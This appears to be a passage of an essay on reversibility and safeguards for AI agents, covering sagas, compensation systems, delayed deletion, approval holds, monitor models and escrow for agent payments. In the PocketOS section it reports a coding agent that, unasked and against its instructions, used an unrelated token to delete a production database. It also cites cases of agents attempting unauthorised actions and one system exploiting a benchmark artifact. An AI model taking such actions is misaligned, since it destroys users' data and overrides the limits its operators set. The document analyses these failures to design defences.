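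Restoring even a correct copy can be a mistake if other people use the same data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) gives the example of an airline's count of reserved seats. Suppose 40 seats are taken when an agent books one by mistake, which makes 41, and three other passengers then book, which makes 44. Restoring the old value of 40 would drop the three valid reservations from the count. The right correction, called compensation, is to subtract one, which gives 43.

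A simple way to make deletions undoable is to delay them. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, keeps a deleted volume (a virtual disk) recoverable for 48 hours. In Abdelwahab's outline, a program receives the request, calculates when the deletion should happen and marks the volume accordingly. The data stay on the disk until then, so the user can still cancel the deletion. The company has to store unwanted data for two more days, which usually costs little.

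Delayed deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the earlier example, acting at once was worth 8.8 because somebody always undid the mistake. If people notice the bad outcome with probability *d*, and otherwise lose the full 50, the value of acting at once is 4 + 4.8*d*. This exceeds the 8 from waiting only if *d* is above five in six. People notice a missing production database within minutes, but they may not notice a wrong figure in an old invoice for months, after the retention period has ended.

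### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem developed the saga to handle long database transactions. A database normally locks the records that a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so one that lasts for hours holds up other users who need them. They proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, each of which releases its records as soon as it finishes. Other users can then see and act on half-finished work, so a program can't simply erase that work if a later step fails.

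The programmer therefore writes a compensating step *C*ᵢ for each step *T*ᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either the whole sequence

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or a partial sequence followed by its compensation in reverse order,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

where *j* is less than *n*. The last step needs no compensation, because once it succeeds the saga is complete. The system records each command in a log before acting on it. After a crash, it can read the log to find out which steps finished and which of those it still has to compensate.

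*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents built on language models. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. Agents plan the trip with the user, and the software then makes five bookings as a saga.

| Step | Booking | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Flight to Berlin | Cancel and pay the airline's fee |
| *T*₂ | Berlin hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
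| *T*₃ | Train to Cologne | Cancel under the railway's policy |
| *T*₄ | Cologne hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| *T*₅ | Flight home | None needed if this is the last step |

Suppose the first three bookings succeed but the Cologne hotel is full, so *T*₄ fails and leaves nothing to cancel. The software finds the three booking references in its log, then cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order. The reverse order ensures that it never cancels a booking while a later one still depends on it. The traveller isn't left with a half-booked trip but may have paid three cancellation fees, so the compensation can be incomplete even when every step works.

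Cancelling everything because one hotel is full would often be foolish. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system saves its position partway through and continues from there after a failure. With a save-point after the train booking, the software could try another Cologne hotel and cancel the earlier bookings only if it found none. A designer can also schedule the booking that is hardest to cancel last, so that no later booking can fail and require the software to undo it.

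### Tests with language-model agents

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, alongside Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 working alone. In one problem, friends have to collect each other from Boston airport, run two errands and reach a wedding by 3 p.m. At 1 p.m. a traffic accident triples journey times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver named Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there by 12:40 under the original plan. SagaLLM prevents this kind of error by keeping a log of completed actions outside the model's context.

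These tests are better evidence for keeping a log than for compensation. Chang and Geng compared schedules, gave no success rates and made no real bookings. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but o1 also produced a plan that got everyone to the wedding on time. They considered that plan feasible but too cautious.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), tested compensation more directly. Their system, RAC, records every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and finally compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. It then tells the agent what happened. In simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, where the instructions described the possible failures, an ordinary agent succeeded 82% of the time, while SagaLLM and RAC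 both reached 97%.

Unexpected failures were much harder. In one task, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the researchers had rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent then had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed in all three runs, even when its prompt explained how to recover. SagaLLM recovered in one run of three and RAC in two. When Perera and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed in all three runs. They attribute such declines to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it, which makes their comparison with this rival system less certain. But the failures show that adding a saga to an agent does not guarantee a clean reversal. In these tests, RAC still usually relied on a language model's judgement to work out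 which tool reverses which.

Recovery can also be excessive. On a scheduling problem with a permanently broken machine, SagaLLM, running without its usual limits, replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating steps before it gave up. These steps were harmless in a simulation, but a travel agency that made and cancelled bookings at that rate would soon run out of money, and airlines would probably stop dealing with it.

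The strongest evidence for the second view comes from STRATUS. One of its agents detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. A program measures the severity of the fault before and after the repair with the formula

*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × lost capacity

where the weights *w* are positive. If the repair has left *μ* no higher than before, the program keeps the changes. Otherwise an undo agent restores the earlier state, and the repair agent can try something else. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

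Chen and colleagues prove that severity between repairs never exceeds its starting level. A repair that the program keeps has not raised severity, a repair that it undoes returns the system to its previous state, and the agents that only read data change nothing. They assume that only one agent can change the system at a time and that the undo always works. The proof also doesn't cover severity during a repair. In the faulty-update example, the cloud service's customers would have faced a severity of 30 until the undo finished.

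To meet the second assumption, STRATUS allows only actions that can be undone. It replaces some destructive actions with recoverable ones and blocks the rest. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much the undo contributed, using GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
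|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without an undo took more time and money than retrying with one but solved only a third as many problems. The gain therefore came from the undo, not the extra attempts. Each failed repair left the system in a worse state, so the next attempt rarely succeeded. The result is good evidence that undo makes a fallible agent useful. A current model would probably get more repairs right on the first attempt, so the gap might be smaller today.

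STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems in a second benchmark, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight problems it took advantage of an artificial feature of the test that made faults disappear when the agent restarted the affected component. Real faults such as a wrong setting would survive a restart.

Few developers have built anything comparable. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, about 6%, included any way to roll back decisions that depended on stored information, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it took. In contrast, 269 dealt with retrieving information. The survey gave no separate figure for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments. Ding and colleagues caution that their collection is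 not a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the share in the whole literature is probably lower.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the accident the next day, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account after recovering the data.

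According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found two credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that authorises commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, which deleted the database within nine seconds.

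The agent's instructions had forbidden destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but this account fits the other details of the incident. If it is right, training the agent to avoid irreversible changes might not have helped, because the agent would have judged this deletion minor.

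Crane lost his backups along with the database. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane restored the latest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Recent customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe still had their records and kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

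Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane and Railway both said the data had been restored. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had also hidden the ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable. Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so Railway's is the better source on what survived.

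The two accounts also differ about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict tokens to one workspace or project, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. By either account, a customer who wanted to manage web domains could easily end up with a token that could delete a production database.

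Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented the crisis. A volume deleted through its website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface and to the backups, and says it will reconsider how customers create tokens.

This case supports the second view. The data survived because Railway held a copy that the agent could not reach, and the fix extended an existing undo feature, which protects customers from any agent's mistakes. The deletion was reversible in the practical sense, since Crane could turn to someone able to restore the data. But he did not know this for more than a day, and the recovery could not undo the disruption to his customers that Saturday.

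A delay on deleting volumes also does not prevent the deletion of data inside them. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer reported that an accidental command had deleted a whole section of its database. The volume remained, so the new delay did not apply. The customer asked for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS, but a reply explained that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of volumes. An agent with ordinary database access could run the same command.

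### When recovery fails

Recovery is independent of the agent's judgement only if the agent can't damage the means of recovery. PocketOS's ordinary backups didn't meet this condition, and some agent software has a similar weakness. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, a program that runs an agent's tools and keeps its recovery records in a single process. When the researchers caused a fault in that process, the program lost every affected session.

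Defenders reply that engineers already know how to prevent this. They can keep copies in a separate account, withhold that account's credentials from the agent, and delay deleting backups as well as data. This reply is convincing for data the user controls. However, someone has to check the setup before an accident, ideally by restoring a copy. Crane was paying for a backup feature and learned how it worked only after the deletion.

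Compensating steps can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem consider one that contains a bug or tries to read a missing file. The system can then neither finish the saga nor cancel it, and trying again will probably produce the same error. They suggest writing an alternative version of the step or calling a programmer, which they admit is not elegant. The risk grows with the length of the saga. If each compensating step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step reversal succeeds 86% of the time and a ten-step reversal only 60%.

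RAC has a further weakness, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge. If it can't find a compensating step for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is sensible for a weather lookup but wrong for an email, which has no compensating step because nobody can take it back. STRATUS more safely blocks any action without an undo. Developers could also use RAC's option to state in a tool's description which other tool reverses it, so the model doesn't have to guess during a failure.

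Restoring the agent itself can cause a different error, because a checkpoint restores only the agent's own context. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists payment systems and mailboxes among the things that restoring a checkpoint generally leaves unchanged. If an agent saves a checkpoint, pays an invoice and then crashes, the restored agent has no memory of the payment and may pay again.

The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the payment service ignore any payment whose number it has already received. The number must come from a log outside the checkpoint, because a language model may word its request differently the second time and a restored agent could invent a new number. This works well when the service supports it. When the service doesn't, the agent should check whether the payment went through before trying again.

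Agents also use several systems at once, which makes it hard to reverse their changes in a coordinated way. One task might edit files, add rows to a database and call an outside service, each with its own kind of version history or none. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that researchers have studied rollback within databases, workflows and cloud applications, but not across a mix of these systems used by one agent. It proposes attaching a single identifier to everything an agent does in a task. A program could then find every change later, restore a snapshot where one exists and take a compensating action elsewhere. If several agents work in parallel, the program must also avoid undoing one agent's work when it cancels another's. STRATUS avoids this problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which would be impractical for a company with hundreds of agents.

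Some actions have no adequate compensating step. Garcia-Molina and Salem concede that a program that has fired a missile may have no way to undo it. Sending a correction may be enough after an agent gives someone the wrong meeting time, but it does little after the agent leaks a medical record. Defenders of this view can answer that an agent should not take actions it cannot undo, as in STRATUS. That rule is workable for repairing cloud services, where most changes can be undone, but it would prevent an assistant from sending email.

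## Third view: hold actions before they take effect

Supporters of the third view would let an assistant send email and a purchasing agent make final payments, but only after a person or a program has checked each email or payment. Someone can correct a reversible action until the undo expires, but the last chance to catch an error in a final action is just before it takes effect, so the pause belongs there. Pausing an agent that is reading files or editing a draft only slows it down.

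Unlike an undo, a hold doesn't depend on someone noticing the mistake afterwards. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that this may take hours or days.

The pauses need not be frequent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that paused only before irreversible actions would stop about eight times in 1,000 actions.

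Nor does the check have to be very good. In the earlier worked example, waiting was worth 8 and acting at once 4, but waiting always revealed a bad outcome. If a check catches the bad outcome only with probability *q*, its value is 3 + 5*q*, so it is worthwhile if it catches more than one error in five. In general, a hold is better than acting at once when

*c* < *q* × *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of waiting, *p* the probability of the bad outcome and *L* the loss.

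### What releases a hold

The kinds of hold differ most in what happens when nobody is paying attention.

| Kind of hold | What lets the action go ahead | If nobody pays attention |
|---|---|---|
| Approval point | A person agrees | The action never happens |
| Spending limit | The payment is within the limit | Small payments go through and large ones do not |
| Cancel window | The window closes without an objection | The action goes ahead |
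| Timelock | The fixed period ends | The action can go ahead |
| Escrow | The contract's conditions hold | It depends on the contract |

An approval point is a step where the agent must stop until a person agrees. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command or changes a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

A spending limit can block a payment without a person reviewing it. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, provides payment software for agents that can cap each payment, cap the total over a rolling period, and restrict which assets the agent may spend and whom it may pay. With limits of $20 a payment and $100 a day, a faulty agent can lose at most $100 in a day. Overman and Bayati's penalty does not cap losses in this way. A spending limit also works when the agent is wrong about its balance, so a suitable one would have blocked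 Lobstar Wilde's transfer. But the limit has to cover the right asset, since a cap on SOL alone would not have stopped the agent from giving away another token.

With a cancel window, the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Many email programs offer an "undo" for sent messages by waiting a few seconds before sending them. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions follows the same principle.

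A timelock is a stricter kind of hold for smart contracts. An authorized person queues an action, and the contract records the action and the earliest time it can run. Until then, anyone can inspect it, and designers usually give some account the power to cancel it. Nobody can shorten the wait, including the person who queued the action.

Banks can hold payments too. In the UK, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days from receiving the order. The bank can do this only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need the extra time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting interest or charges.

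This is a good example of a selective hold because ordinary payments still go through at normal speed. A bank could use the rule if an agent tried to pay a stranger who had lied about having a sick relative, but not merely because the agent had entered too large an amount by mistake. The rule's effect on fraud is hard to isolate because another rule, which made banks reimburse many victims of payment scams, took effect in the same month, October 2024.

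### Why x402 payments are final

No bank can delay a blockchain payment, and agents can increasingly make these payments without human help. x402 is a protocol for paying inside a web request. Fachler's *x402 on Stellar* says that Coinbase launched it in May 2025 and later handed it to a foundation. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which had been in web standards for decades but hardly anyone used. Payments are in stablecoins, blockchain tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the US dollar.

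Suppose an agent requests a weather report. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent's software signs an authorisation for that amount and resends the request with the signature. A service called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then returns the report. In Fachler's example this costs a tenth of a cent, and the agent needs no account, card or subscription.

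The signature fixes the amount, the recipient and an expiry time, so nobody can alter the payment on the way. Once the transfer settles, only the seller can return the money, because it has gone straight to the seller's address. Coinbase tells developers that payments under the two main versions of x402 are irreversible once settled and that there are no chargebacks. In its view, this protects sellers from fraudulent reversals and leaves buyers to choose carefully whom they pay. A refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make. MPP's *Refunds* explains that the Machine Payments Protocol, another scheme for payments by software, also leaves refunds to the seller.

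A settled payment also doesn't show that the buyer got anything useful. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the blockchain confirms only the transfer, so a seller can keep a valid payment after delivering the wrong thing.

Coinbase aims to settle 95% of payments on Base, one of the blockchains it supports, within 0.9 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to step in. So either the hold must come before the agent signs, as a limit or an approval step, or the money must go somewhere other than the seller's address.

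### A payment through Circle's Refund Protocol

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, proposed the second option. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) describes a smart contract that holds a payment in escrow while the buyer can still complain. A third party called the arbiter settles disputes but cannot simply take the money.

Suppose an agent buys hiking boots for $200 and the arbiter has set a lockup period of 14 days. The agent's software calls the contract with the seller's address, the amount and a refund address. The $200 goes to the contract, and the seller treats the order as paid and ships the boots.

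If nobody complains, the seller can withdraw the $200 after 14 days without asking the arbiter. If the boots arrive worn, the user can ask the seller for a refund, which the seller can send through the contract. If the seller refuses, the user can appeal to the arbiter. The arbiter can order a refund, but only to the address the buyer gave at the start. This restriction separates the arbiter from an ordinary escrow agent, who holds the money and could steal it.

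If the seller doesn't want to wait two weeks for every payment, the arbiter can permit early withdrawal for a fee, provided the seller has signed its agreement to the terms. In Circle's example, the arbiter keeps only 5% of a seller's receipts in escrow as a buffer against disputes.

That buffer can be too small to cover even one refund. A seller with ten $200 sales, for example, would leave only $100 in the contract. The arbiter could then pay the full $200 from its own balance, and the contract would record a $200 debt for the seller to repay out of future sales. If the arbiter's balance were also too small, the refund would fail. When sellers withdraw early, the buyer's protection therefore depends partly on whether the arbiter is willing and able to lend.

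Circle acknowledges other problems. A dishonest arbiter could buy goods from a second address, keep them and grant itself a refund. Some customers who pay through a company that holds their tokens may have no refund address of their own, though an agent with its own wallet would. Each payment also needs a deposit and a later withdrawal, which costs more in network fees than a direct transfer.

### Escrow in x402

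Developers have proposed similar protection for x402 itself. The furthest along is authCapture, which A1igator (2026) proposed in *Add authCapture scheme specification* for a project on refundable payments. The maintainers accepted it into the x402 specifications on 13 May 2026. It uses existing contracts from the Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify released in 2025.

Under authCapture, the buyer's signature moves the money into escrow. An address named in the payment terms can then capture the money, which pays the seller, or void the payment, which returns it to the buyer. If neither happens before the deadline, the buyer can reclaim the money. Under Circle's contract, by contrast, the seller can collect a payment that everyone has forgotten. Buyers who seldom check what their agents have bought are better off with authCapture, as long as nobody captures the payment by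 mistake.

The specification also has a faster version that pays the seller at once and allows a refund later. A reviewer asked where the refund money would come from and suggested that leaving the funds in escrow would be simpler. A1igator agreed that long escrow is always better for the buyer but replied that reliable sellers want their money quickly. The refund might come from the seller, a bond or a marketplace that guarantees it.

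Escrow for larger purchases must also keep time with the seller's own systems. An airline may hold a seat while a contract holds the fare. If the escrow expires first, the buyer might take back the money just as the airline issues the ticket. If the airline's hold expires first, the buyer's money stays locked up for a seat that may have gone to someone else. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose a safety margin to prevent the first problem:

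*M* = time to send the transaction + time to enter a block + time to become final + clock error

If these are 20, 10, 20 and 10 seconds and the escrow expires at noon, the airline must issue the ticket by 11:59. The contract does not pay for tickets issued later. The design is sensible, but Mohammadkhani and colleagues, whose company would run the service, have not yet published measurements of it in use.

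Few buyers can rely on escrow in practice. The x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* lists three ways to pay, and authCapture is not one of them. Coinbase's software for buyers can sign authCapture payments by default, but the company lists only the other three for its facilitator and still tells sellers to handle authorisation holds in their own billing systems. One of the three, batch-settlement, does use an escrow, but to save fees. The buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller can cash the vouchers whether or not the buyer was satisfied.

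Demand for escrow may be low as well. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each, and few people would want a dispute procedure for a purchase that small. However, 85% of the payments took place within groups of linked addresses, so they are weak evidence of real trade. The escrow specification was then less than six weeks old, but even upto, a listed scheme in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, had earned no more than $1,041 for the eleven addresses that advertised it.

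### How well people check

The main objection to approval points is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and says that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue".

That figure doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept 93% of the agent's proposals if 93% of them were sound. The more important number is *q*, the share of bad proposals that people catch, and the best way to measure it would be to plant known errors among the requests. Some evidence suggests that *q* is above zero. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to do something its user had not authorised, and some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

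Supervision also changes with experience. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It advises against rules that require approval for every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

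This advice is reasonable for editing code, where a user who steps in late can still restore the old version. It is much weaker for final actions, which can finish before a user has time to step in. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database with one command, and an x402 payment settles in about a second. The interruptions are also weak evidence of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

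*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also argues that agents need more than a human in the loop, and discusses auditing, monitoring and steering. An audit comes too late to stop a final action, though it might prevent the next one.

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible also needs some caution. Claude classified each action on its own, and it couldn't tell from a single delete command whether a backup existed. Almost half of the actions came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse, so the share could be much higher for an agent that handles payments or correspondence. Some actions were probably tests with no real effect. Anthropic also found that a person was involved in some way in 73% of actions, but this figure is an upper bound and an average over all actions, so people may not have been reviewing the irreversible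 ones. On the most complex tasks, where a reviewer would have the most to catch, the figure was 67%, compared with 87% on the simplest.

If people get tired of reviewing actions, a program can do some of the checking. Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit a project without approval, partly because users can review those edits through version control. A second model checks riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has blocked.

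In Anthropic's tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 unauthorised ones. With so few unauthorised actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to catch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

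Cursor, which makes the coding agent that PocketOS used, reports that a similar checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find a safer way to continue, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Automated checks can therefore reduce the number of prompts, which should help people concentrate on those that remain. These figures don't measure how many dangerous actions get through.

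### Matching the check to the stakes

A hold can cost more than the error it prevents. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends ten seconds on each payment costs about 8 cents per payment. The average x402 payment is 32 cents, so at that size review would save money only if more than a quarter of payments were wrong, even if the reviewer caught every error. For $500 payments, it would save money if more than one in 6,000 were wrong.

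*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in 2025 by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, proposes varying the checks on an agent's actions according to how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could reverse it, and what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure. The paper recommends layering checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

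The earlier worked example shows why the choice of check should depend on the stakes. An automated check that has the error rates Anthropic measured and costs nothing to run is worth about 8.1, slightly more than a perfect human check that costs 1. If the possible loss rises from 50 to 5,000, the human check is still worth 8 because the reviewer stops all bad actions, but the automated check is worth −76 because it misses 17% of them. Anthropic likewise says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode does pass control to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, but these thresholds are the same however large a loss each action could cause.

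Approval can also come too late. If a supplier's invoice is due at midnight and the user is asleep, an approval point will make the agent miss the deadline. The user can avoid this by approving payments to a particular recipient in advance, up to a maximum amount, and keeping the approval point for everything else. That works for predictable bills, but the agent will sometimes have to miss an unexpected opportunity.

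Partnership on AI classes financial transactions, deletions and messages as irreversible. This list is a useful starting point, but it would treat a card payment that the network can reverse like an irreversible stablecoin transfer. Holding every action on the list would bring back many of the unnecessary prompts that cause fatigue.

### Poor judges and patient attackers

Escrow also requires someone to decide whether the seller delivered. A reviewer of the authCapture proposal noted that the basic version of x402 already takes no payment when the server fails. The remaining disputes are mostly about customers who dislike what they received, which the reviewer called inherently subjective. A1igator agreed and said the underlying protocol leaves such decisions to whoever implements it. An arbiter might be able to tell that a parcel never arrived, but not whether a market report was worth $50.

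Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that a signed receipt in their design records that the seller's system reported a delivery but doesn't prove that the delivery took place. If the operator wrongly releases the money, the buyer has to use a challenge period or ask for a refund.

One reply is to replace the arbiter with a mathematical proof. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes an escrow that pays only when the seller proves that it carried out an agreed computation. The proof could show that the seller ran the model the buyer paid for, but not that the answer was any good, and the method doesn't apply to physical goods such as boots. For many purchases, a more practical reply is to keep arbiters without requiring them to judge quality. They can deal with missing goods and obvious substitutions, and buyers can keep their payments small when quality is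 a matter of taste.

Attackers can also spread a theft over time in many small payments, which a limit on each payment won't stop. Zhang and colleagues warn that individually valid payments can together exceed what the user intended. Limits on the daily or monthly total are a good defence because they cap the loss even when nobody recognises the pattern.

Waiting is a harder problem with cancel windows and escrow because they release the action when time runs out. Under Circle's contract, a dishonest seller gets paid if the buyer doesn't complain before the lockup ends. Users who let agents shop for them may be slow to open the parcel, and a defect may take months to appear. A longer lockup would catch more of these cases, but it would also make honest sellers wait longer for payment. Timelocks involve a similar trade-off, since a fixed delay gives people time to notice an attack but also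 delays urgent repairs. Designers can provide a faster route for repairs, but an attacker might use it too.

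## Fourth view: keep actions final and decide in advance who bears the loss

A hold protects the user by making the recipient wait. A seller might ship a pair of boots and then wait two weeks for the money to leave escrow. An undo can be worse for the seller, since it takes back money that has already arrived. Supporters of the fourth view argue that a payment is useful only if the recipient can rely on it, so when an agent makes a mistake, somebody should cover the loss with a second payment and leave the first one in place.

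The argument is strongest where recipients spend money quickly. Suppose an agent buys $500 of machine parts that its user never wanted. The dealer spends the money on new stock within a minute, and the dealer's supplier spends it on freight. Reversing the purchase would either leave the dealer $500 short or require undoing two legitimate payments as well. Compensating the user takes one payment from whoever agreed in advance to bear the loss.

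In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, Nakamoto argued that the mere possibility of reversing a payment is expensive. Merchants whose payments can be reversed ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need and accept some fraud as unavoidable. Disputes also need a mediator, whose costs make very small payments impractical. This applies well to agents, whose x402 payments are very small on average. Nakamoto expected buyers to protect themselves through escrow. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists finality among the services that let people trust financial obligations at scale, and expects agents' payments to need the same kind of infrastructure.

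### Why payment systems sought finality

Bankhaus Herstatt was only the 35th largest bank in Germany, according to Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, but its failure influenced settlement rules for decades. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes the day it failed in *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026). On 26 June 1974, other banks paid Herstatt Deutsche marks in Frankfurt and expected dollars from it in New York later that day. The German authorities closed Herstatt at 3.30 p.m. Frankfurt time, and its correspondent bank in New York then stopped all dollar payments from its account, so the banks that had paid marks did not receive their dollars.

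Finality partly caused these losses, because nobody could recall the marks. New York's banks responded by making payments less final. At first they held payments back until the relevant accounts had enough money, which almost froze the clearing process and kept it running until 1 a.m. on two or three days. On 1 July, the New York Clearing House began letting banks recall a payment on the morning of the next business day.

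Banks rarely used this right. Norman quotes an official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who counted two or three recalls a day, all involving small banks. But the right made every international payment through New York uncertain overnight. On 16 July, the chairman of London's clearing banks complained of "severe financial and commercial repercussions" and asked New York to restore payments without a right of recall. Dutch bankers sent a similar complaint a week later. The merchant bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

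These complaints are good evidence that a rarely used right of recall can worry everyone who might have to return money, but weaker evidence of how much damage the right did, because banks also feared that another bank would fail. Schroders blamed its difficulties on Herstatt, not on the recall rule.

The lasting remedy was to link the two payments. Under payment versus payment, the transfer of one currency becomes final only if the transfer of the other does too, so neither bank can lose the full amount when the other fails. CLS Bank has offered this service since 2002. BIS found that 36% of daily currency settlement in April 2025, or just over $5 trillion, worked this way, while more than $1.4 trillion a day was still fully exposed. An agent that pays for data through x402 before receiving it faces much the same risk as Herstatt's trading partners did.

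International standards now call for finality. In 2012, a committee of central banks (now called CPMI) and an organisation of securities regulators (IOSCO) issued the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*. Under Principle 8, a payment system should provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the value date, the day the payment is due. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) contain a matching rule, and its guidance warns against deferring settlement to the next business day, as New York did in 1974.

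### A final transfer can leave a debt

Legal finality also has to hold if the sender goes bankrupt. The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC on settlement finality in payment and securities settlement systems* (1998) ensures this for systems designated by a member state. A transfer order that a bank enters before insolvency proceedings begin remains binding on everyone. Nobody can revoke it after the moment set by the system's rules, and the proceedings have no retroactive effect. An order entered after proceedings begin is binding only if the system carries it out on the same business day and its operator can show that it neither knew nor should have known about them.

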